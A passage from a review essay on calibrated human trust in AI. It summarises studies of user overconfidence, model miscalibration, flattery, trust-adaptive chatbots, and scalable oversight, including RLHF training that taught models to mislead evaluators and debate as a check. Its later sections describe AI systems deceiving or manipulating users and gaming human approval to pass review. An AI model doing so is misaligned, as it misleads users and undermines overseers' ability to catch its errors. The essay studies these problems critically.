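| Calibration error, users | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Discrimination, model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, users | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues found that users generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers did much better on both measures, so the models had information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey. The researchers call these differences between models and users the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

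The discrimination gap is more convincing than the calibration gap, which was small for GPT-4o mini. Users' apparent overconfidence also depends partly on which questions the researchers chose. They picked questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the trivia set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of those questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. Someone who expected it to get 85% right would have seemed overconfident in the experiment, despite being right about the larger sample.

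In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People were more confident in an answer when the model said it was more sure and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only the answer and a statement of how sure it was.

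The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability. Here, users' discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the same data to choose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure". But for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 originally.

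Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording didn't make those answers more accurate. They knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. Being better able to tell right answers from wrong ones would probably be more useful to someone who could look the answer up.

### What one answer suggests about the next

Users also have to guess what a model can do from the few things they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

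People mostly didn't revise their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. BERT, a small language model, was able to learn to predict the revisions they did make. It predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

Some of these inferences were wrong. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a football team but failed on another with almost the same wording.

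Vafa and colleagues argue that because of such mistakes, a more capable model can do worse in use. They scored eight models, from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4, on how well people's expectations (as predicted by BERT) matched the model's answers. The score for each question was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the probability people would give to its being right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then divided the total by the highest possible total. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57, and Alpaca worst, at 0.47. With α = 99, for uses where errors are very costly, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca.

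This reversal suggests that people are no better at foreseeing GPT-4's errors than Alpaca's, but it doesn't show that using GPT-4 would harm them more often. When α is 99, almost all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to 1 minus people's average confidence on those questions. That confidence was slightly above 60% for both models. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the advantage GPT-4 gets from making fewer errors.

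### Inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how people judge medical answers from GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated its answers, 56% of which fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 people rated a mixture of these answers and the doctors' original replies without knowing who had written them.

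| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| How well people understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

Trust seems to have been only weakly related to accuracy, since the high-accuracy and low-accuracy GPT-3 answers differed by just 0.2 points in rated trustworthiness. The low-accuracy answers also got slightly higher trust ratings than the doctors' replies, though that difference was not statistically significant.

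The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of overtrust than the paper's title implies. Other physicians rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' replies without knowing the source, and their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of these physicians marked as "maybe" accurate.

Writing quality may explain part of the result. Some doctors typed carelessly, and one reply about taping fingers contains several misspellings and a very long, confusing sentence. People found GPT-3's answers easier to understand, whether or not the answers were accurate. The researchers found no significant differences in length, tone or a standard readability score, but that score doesn't count typing errors.

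### How sure an answer sounds

People respond strongly to expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, measured how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer, depending on how it began. They relied on it 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 96% for "I am certain it's", and 68% for "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence. The answers didn't come from a real model, so these figures reflect the wording alone.

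*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how 404 people responded when a language model expressed uncertainty. First-person expressions such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. This seemed to be because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

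Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. It may, but finding a significant effect for one phrase and not for another isn't enough to show that their effects differ.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no scores.

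Highlighting words made people agree with the model more, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because people took unhighlighted words as safe. The highlighting may also have been a poor guide to factual errors, since a model can be unsure about a word simply because several synonyms would fit.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

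Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these explanations help. They gave 308 people difficult questions, along with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in 2024 using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

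| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with the right answers and lowering it with the wrong ones.

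The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% if they hadn't. People who open links may also be more careful, so what they read may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, which isn't always true of links from real chatbots.

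Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that many people either didn't read the explanation closely or didn't let the contradiction change their minds.

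### Warmth, flattery and apparent minds

Training a language model to be friendlier can make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to write more warmly. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. The study did not measure people's trust in the models. But in the experiment with mental health chatbots described earlier, people who thought the chatbot cared about them rated it as more effective. If a warmer tone has the same effect, training for it could raise trust while lowering accuracy.

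Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models flattered users, endorsing their actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more. Users can rarely look up whether such advice is right, so they may never find out that it was poor.

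*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* notes that human-like qualities may lead to overtrust or undertrust, depending on what users expect. Clara Colombatto and colleagues (2025) asked 410 people what mental states they attributed to a language model, then gave them a task in which they could take its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it was more capable of feelings and experiences took it slightly less often. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a model seem more intelligent would cause people to take its advice more often.

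### Why models' own confidence is a poor guide

Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that models should tell users how confident they are, but models' stated confidence is often too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

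In one experiment, language models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Researchers asked the models to predict the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the prediction was within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables gave the correct probability. The models' average confidence that they were within one year was 34%, while the correct figure was 10%. Their average confidence that they were within 20 years was 81%, while the correct figure was 92%.

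Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task. Their average confidence was 54%, almost exactly the correct probability, whereas the other models averaged 67% confidence when the correct probability was 53%. This result is encouraging, but predicting lifespans is an unusual task, and a model can easily infer that a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year range. It may be much harder for a model to detect that it has recalled a fact about a medicine incorrectly.

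Chatbots are overconfident partly because of how developers train them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 before and after this second stage. On average, the second stage raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13 points. One possible cause is that people prefer confident answers, so the training rewards confidence even when the model is wrong.

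The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. So a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its last answer may get an inflated figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the answer as the user's own reduced the overconfidence.

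A model's confidence can still be useful for comparing answers. The probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, which is possible even if all of a model's figures are too high. A user who can't take "90% sure" literally could still sensibly check an answer marked 60% before one marked 95%.

### How people miss errors in longer tasks

In most of these experiments, people judged one short answer at a time. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks. With help from GPT-4, 77 people recruited from two universities ranked items by usefulness for survival, summarised an article and planned a trip. The researchers planted plausible errors in GPT-4's replies, recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and measured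 how far the errors affected participants' final work.

People who were less affected by the errors tended to read the task carefully first, work more independently after checking a reply, and edit the text they pasted. Those who were more affected tended to skip the careful reading, copy whole sections, and keep returning to the model's replies. Some of them had doubts and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the wrong information, so asking a chatbot about a doubtful claim is a weak safeguard if its reply is the only evidence.

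These patterns don't necessarily reveal trust. The researchers told participants to use the model and set time limits that made its help necessary, so someone who copied a whole section may have been in a hurry. The patterns also don't show that copying causes people to miss errors, since people who care less about a task may both copy more and check less.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* gives some idea of how people think they handle errors in everyday use. In December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, answered a written online survey about ChatGPT. Among those who used language models, 82% knew that the models make things up, and 68% said they had experienced it. More than half of those who had experienced it said they recognised the errors by the poor quality of the content. Well-written errors are harder to recognise that way,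 so the survey probably understates how many people had encountered errors.

About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant reported trusting the information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be right. This sounds more like reliance than trust, since ChatGPT doesn't become less accurate just because a question matters more.

### Whether people now trust too much or too little

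Nearly all of these experiments used older models, and newer ones are much more accurate. This could turn overtrust into undertrust even if users' attitudes stayed the same. For example, GPT-3.5 answered 55% of Steyvers and colleagues' questions correctly, so a user who expected it to be right 80% of the time would overtrust it by 25 percentage points. If a newer model answered 95% of the same questions correctly, that user would undertrust it by 15 points.

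The older experiments can't show which error is more common now. A good test would repeat Steyvers and colleagues' study with a current model and a representative sample of the questions people ask, instead of a set chosen to include many doubtful answers. The more common error may also differ between routine and hard questions.

Even a user who undertrusts an accurate model on average may accept most of its wrong answers, because they look as convincing as the right ones. Users also have fewer chances to learn what a model's errors look like when the model is more accurate. Someone who checks ten answers from a model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of finding no errors.

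## Experiments on training users and on systems that adapt to their trust

People who use an accurate model see few of its errors, so they may need help to learn where it fails. Researchers have tried teaching users about the system or about their own abilities. They have also tried having the system estimate how much its user trusts it and respond when that trust seems too high or too low.

### Teaching people when to rely on a model

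Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people rules for when to use or ignore an AI, each describing one kind of case. To find the rules, they recorded how well people did a task alone and in which cases people chose the AI's answer. An algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people would do better by changing how they relied on the AI. A language model described each group, then revised the description after seeing cases it wrongly included or left out. Some of the same researchers had earlier asked people to work out such patterns from examples, and only half got them right.

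In each lesson, participants judged a case and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule, along with how often people and the AI were right on cases of that kind. In the main experiment, participants had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. Each version had about 50 participants, who judged 20 photographs.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
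| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after practice with feedback but no rules | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with no lessons, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.04). It's less clear that the rules were responsible, because the group that only practised with feedback scored 2.2 points lower than the full-lessons group, and the margin of error on that difference is nearly 4 points.

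Everyone had also read a card giving the AI's accuracy, both overall and for certain kinds of photograph, but these figures were not enough to make people with the AI do better than the AI alone. The figures were hard to use. The AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% of those with one to four, but people who could count the lights wouldn't need the AI.

The lessons made no difference in a second experiment, on multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5. People scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes already revealed its uncertainty, and that there was little to teach because GPT-3.5 scored 73% while people working alone scored only 53%. The researchers measured how often people used the AI's answer but not how much they trusted it. In the traffic-light task,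 use of the AI's answer rose from 17% to 26% of cases after the full lessons.

### Correcting people's view of their own skill

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so people who overrate themselves may reject good advice from an AI they trust. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried to correct such overconfidence in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right. Between the sets, about half did a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained any mistakes.

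People who had overestimated their first score seemed to benefit from the tutorial. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, and from 27% to 41% on questions where they had initially disagreed with the AI, although neither gain met the study's strict standard for significance. Among people who had underestimated their first score, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made this group overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it.

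Chance could produce much the same pattern. Someone who gets lucky on six questions will tend to have underestimated their score and will probably do worse on the next six, and the reverse is true for someone who gets unlucky. The people who had no tutorial provide a check on this, and their accuracy on the second set did not differ significantly from that of the people who had one.

The average error in people's estimates of their scores also fell after the tutorial, from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but it would probably have fallen anyway because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate had been exactly right. Trust in the AI barely changed, from 3.00 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The study therefore provides little evidence that correcting people's self-assessment improves reliance, though with six questions per set it could easily have missed a modest effect.

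### When feedback is late or missing

Feedback after every case has had mixed results in teaching people about themselves and the AI. It helped many of Li and Steyvers's participants learn that an AI's low confidence meant it was probably right. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people's trust didn't follow an aid's changing reliability, even though they saw the right answer every time. Feedback may work best when there is one stable pattern to find, and people given a written rule don't have to find the pattern themselves.

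Outside the laboratory, people often learn late or never whether an answer was right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) points out that people may still change how much they trust an AI based on how confident they are in their own answers. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people who didn't know how well a model performed relied on it more if it agreed with them on questions they felt sure about.

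Judging an AI by agreement makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, an AI does so with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 66% of questions. They would agree on 70% if the AI became perfect and on 54% if its accuracy fell to 60%. Someone who judged the AI by agreement would therefore see a difference of only 16 percentage points when its accuracy differed by 40.

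Late feedback is harder to learn from. A doctor who discovers a wrong diagnosis months later may not remember what the AI advised, and the AI may have changed since. Feedback can also be one-sided. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on an AI's advice never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

### Showing people a model's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without telling them which assessments were right. Beforehand, one group saw no example assessments, and three others saw examples with high confidence, low confidence or one of each. A fifth group also saw that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output.

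Participants rated their trust in each assessment and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with how well the AI had done. Showing people the limitations affected their ratings of individual assessments, mainly compared with the group that saw no examples, but had no reliable effect on a general trust questionnaire. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. The researchers found no sign that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, though they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of how calibration changed.

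Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the information they received beforehand, but that information may have mattered nearly as much. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual assessments and the AI's performance, while the information added about 3%. But the AI's performance differed between the sets, so this gap would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the information added 5.4%.

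A general warning is less informative than a demonstration, because "This system can make mistakes" doesn't tell users which answers to doubt. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a warning leads someone to reject ten more answers at random, on average nine of those answers will be right. A warning can help if it makes people check answers against another source, but many users already know that chatbots make mistakes and still don't check.

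In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that tracks how much its users trust it. When it estimated that someone trusted it too much, it displayed a fixed warning to verify the output carefully. On 21 of the 26 occasions when the warning appeared without any other intervention, the chatbot's estimate of that person's trust didn't change. The study had only 15 participants and no group without warnings, so it can't show how much effect the warnings had.

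### A system that notices overtrust

Systems that adapt to trust repeatedly estimate how much a person trusts them, compare this with an estimate of their own reliability, and intervene when the gap is too large.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, estimated trust from people's choices. The researchers assumed that a person who gives a machine a task they could do themselves thinks the machine would do it better. They counted the choice as overtrust if the person would do the task better. This definition is narrower than the usual one. Someone who thinks a 60% reliable machine is 90% reliable overtrusts it by most definitions, but not by this one if they would be right only half the time on their own.

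In one experiment, people guided a simulated drone along a road and checked 15 or more places for potholes. At each place they could inspect a photograph themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm cut this to 50%, while people who inspected the photographs themselves were right more than 80% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability. If someone chose the drone during the storm, and had also done so at either of the previous two places, the system gave them a cue.

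| Cue | Share of inspections people did themselves in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Sound | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Message that the choice might not be a good idea | 63% | 72% |

People without cues did barely more inspections themselves during the storm than before it, even though the indicator showed that reliability had dropped. The message was the only cue that clearly outperformed no cue. It also made people significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them, on a standard measure that accounts for guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly in plain accuracy. Of the 194 people who started, the results cover only the 116 who got far enough.

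Okamura and Yamada credit the timing of the cues. They may be right, but no participants saw the same message at random times or throughout the storm, so the wording alone could explain the result. The system also had an advantage few real ones would have, because the researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves and knew roughly how well people would do.

### Robots and assistants that respond to trust

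Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues went further in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), with a robot that took into account how its actions would affect a person's trust. The robot cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. It estimated the person's trust from whether they stepped in, and predicted how each success or failure would change that trust. It learned to move plastic bottles first and leave a wine glass until the person had seen it succeed. This improved the team's performance in experiments with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The results also suggested that maximising trust need not maximise performance. For example, if the robot were likely to break the glass, it would be better for the person to step in.

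Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI assistant that changed what it told people based on their trust in it. For each of 30 questions, participants saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors making diagnoses reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

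When trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When it was above 8, the assistant added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, 30 people answered science questions with this adaptive help and 30 without it. The table covers moments when trust was low or high.

| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers, low or high trust | 58% | 68% |
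| Right advice rejected after disagreement, low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted after disagreement, high trust | 56% | 42% |

Showing the same explanations all the time generally helped less, and supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. In another experiment, making people wait ten seconds before accepting advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

However, the assistant responded to people's trust without checking whether it was too high or too low. Someone who rated their trust at 9 would still see reasons to doubt the AI, even if it was right 95% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's actual capability. The results therefore show that people made better decisions at certain moments, but not that their trust became better calibrated.

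Their assistant also had to ask people about their trust after every question, which would soon annoy most users. The researchers tried five ways to estimate trust from the record of questions and answers instead. The best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. None was good at detecting low or high trust, so estimating trust may be harder than deciding how to respond to it.

### A gap crosses the threshold

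Ding and colleagues' chatbot, called CRiDiT, does compare the two quantities. It calculates

gap = H − M

where H is its estimate of the user's trust and M is its estimate of its own trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. H depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on their ratings. For M, a researcher watched each session and entered evidence about the chatbot's good and bad behaviour. A gap above a threshold counts as overtrust, and one below minus the threshold counts as undertrust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

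One participant without legal training produced these figures:

| Step | H | M | Gap | Verdict at a threshold of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 | Undertrust |
| 4 | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 | Overtrust |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 | Overtrust |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 | Overtrust |
| 8 | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 | Calibrated |

At step 4 the participant's trust rose and the gap crossed the threshold. At step 5 the researcher planted a flaw in the chatbot's answer, and M fell. H did not fall until step 6, because the chatbot recorded the flaw before the participant saw and rated the answer. At step 8 the chatbot corrected an answer, which raised M and closed the gap.

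The chatbot took its starting value for M from the underlying model's score on a general exam, which is a poor measure of how well it handles legal evidence. All 15 participants' initial trust was below that score, so the chatbot classed every one of them as undertrusting before they had used it. Its fixed message for undertrusting users was that it performed well in general and that they could rely on it.

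H also comes from a mixture of choices and ratings, while M comes from one observer's judgements, so the same number may not represent the same level on both. With the chosen thresholds, the chatbot would have had reason to intervene on 103 of 144 steps. Ding and colleagues treat these as faults to correct in the next version and don't claim that the chatbot improved calibration.

### When the system gains from being trusted

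A system that can estimate a person's trust could also be used to exploit it. A system meant to calibrate trust should respond both when trust is too high for its reliability and when it is too low. But a company that earns more when people use its system has an incentive to make it respond only when trust is low, even if the system's reliability is lower still. Even without that intent, developers who reward a chatbot whenever users accept its answers will train it to produce whatever messages raise acceptance, whether or not the answers are right.

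Some messages of this kind already work. In the hospital delivery experiment described earlier, denials and untrue explanations kept people trusting robots they would have done better not to send. Researchers trying to improve reliance have also used mild deception. Srinivasan and Thomason told people that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra reasoning, to see whether this would stop them from dismissing good advice. It didn't help. Another team's method adjusts an AI's displayed confidence to change how much people rely on it. Mozannar and colleagues criticise this method for deliberately misleading users about the AI's ability.

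Lebiere and colleagues describe how an attacker could also remove the information that operators use to judge a system, or make the system fail while its display still shows that all is well. A few well-timed failures might make people trust a working system too little.

Srinivasan and Thomason propose that developers tell users when an AI is modelling their trust, and oppose using such a model to misrepresent what the AI believes. Disclosure would help, but users still wouldn't know whether the system was correcting their trust or just increasing it. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that persuades someone to accept a few more of its answers each week.

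Developers could also reward a system for its users' right decisions rather than for their agreement with it, but only where someone can establish which decisions were right. Someone other than the developer could estimate the system's reliability, since a company that overstates it will mistake appropriate trust for undertrust. Ding and colleagues want future versions of their chatbot to record the type and time of each intervention, which would let an auditor check whether the chatbot mostly pushed trust upwards. The auditor could then switch the adaptation off for some users and compare how often people accepted right and wrong answers with and without it.

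## Experiments on judging AI work that people cannot check themselves

An auditor can compare how often people accept right and wrong answers only if someone knows which answers are right. For some of the work AI now does, such as long programs and proofs of open problems, very few people could check the answers unaided. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. Such supervision depends on calibrated trust, and especially on discrimination, because overseers have to catch errors in work that looks right without losing the benefit of sound work by rejecting it.

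Suppose an AI produces 100 pieces of work, 90 of them sound, and an overseer approves 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones. Of the 93 or 94 pieces she approves, 8 are flawed, or 8.6%, compared with 10% without her review. She also rejects four or five sound pieces to catch two flawed ones.

Her errors matter more if developers train the system on her approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let q be the share of outputs that are right, and let a and b be the shares of right and wrong outputs that she approves. Then

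approval rate = qa + (1 − q)b

Let q be the share of an AI's outputs that are correct, a the approval rate for correct outputs, and b the approval rate for wrong ones. Raising accuracy by one percentage point increases overall approval by (a − b) points, while raising the approval rate for wrong outputs by one point increases it by (1 − q) points. If q is 0.6, a is 0.8 and b is 0.7, these increases are 0.1 and 0.4 points. Training would then reward making wrong outputs more convincing four times as much as improving accuracy, even though nobody intended it to. If a and b were equal, improving accuracy would not increase approval.

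### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small language models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers trained both with automatic rewards in place of human approval. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses.

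People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
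| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but their incorrect programs had become harder to read and sometimes passed every test the students wrote. In one reading condition, people did worse than chance.

This is doubtful evidence about ordinary training, though researchers have often cited it as such. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that at least 86% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were never given the passage. When Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human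 study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that many companies also cut long texts, and that real evaluators have no time to check long references.

Both results fit the formula. A reward model without access to the passage has little basis for scoring right answers higher, so a and b are nearly equal and only persuasion raises the reward. When the reward model has the passage, being right raises the reward too. How misleading a commercial model becomes should therefore depend on how well its evaluators can check its work, which neither experiment measured. The critics accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

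### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

Many current models write a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find errors by reading it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people with a high-school education eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI, DeepSeek R1, had answered half of them correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

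| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this less well than the researchers suggest. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 21 points for both traces and two-sided arguments, compared with 6 points for the answer alone. The conclusion about persuasion fits one-sided arguments somewhat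 better, since people who saw those accepted more of both right and wrong answers.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of what they could learn from an explanation. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the traces in only 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they contained no record of how R1 reached its answer.

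### Two models before a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In early tests, Alicia Parrish and colleagues used short debates between people and found no benefit on hard reading questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a better result with language models as debaters. The judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single model that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help.

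When a language model was the judge, more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, whereas a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate. Human judges' confidence was better calibrated after debates than after hearing a single adviser, though it was slightly too low. Keeping only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. An organisation could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second check.

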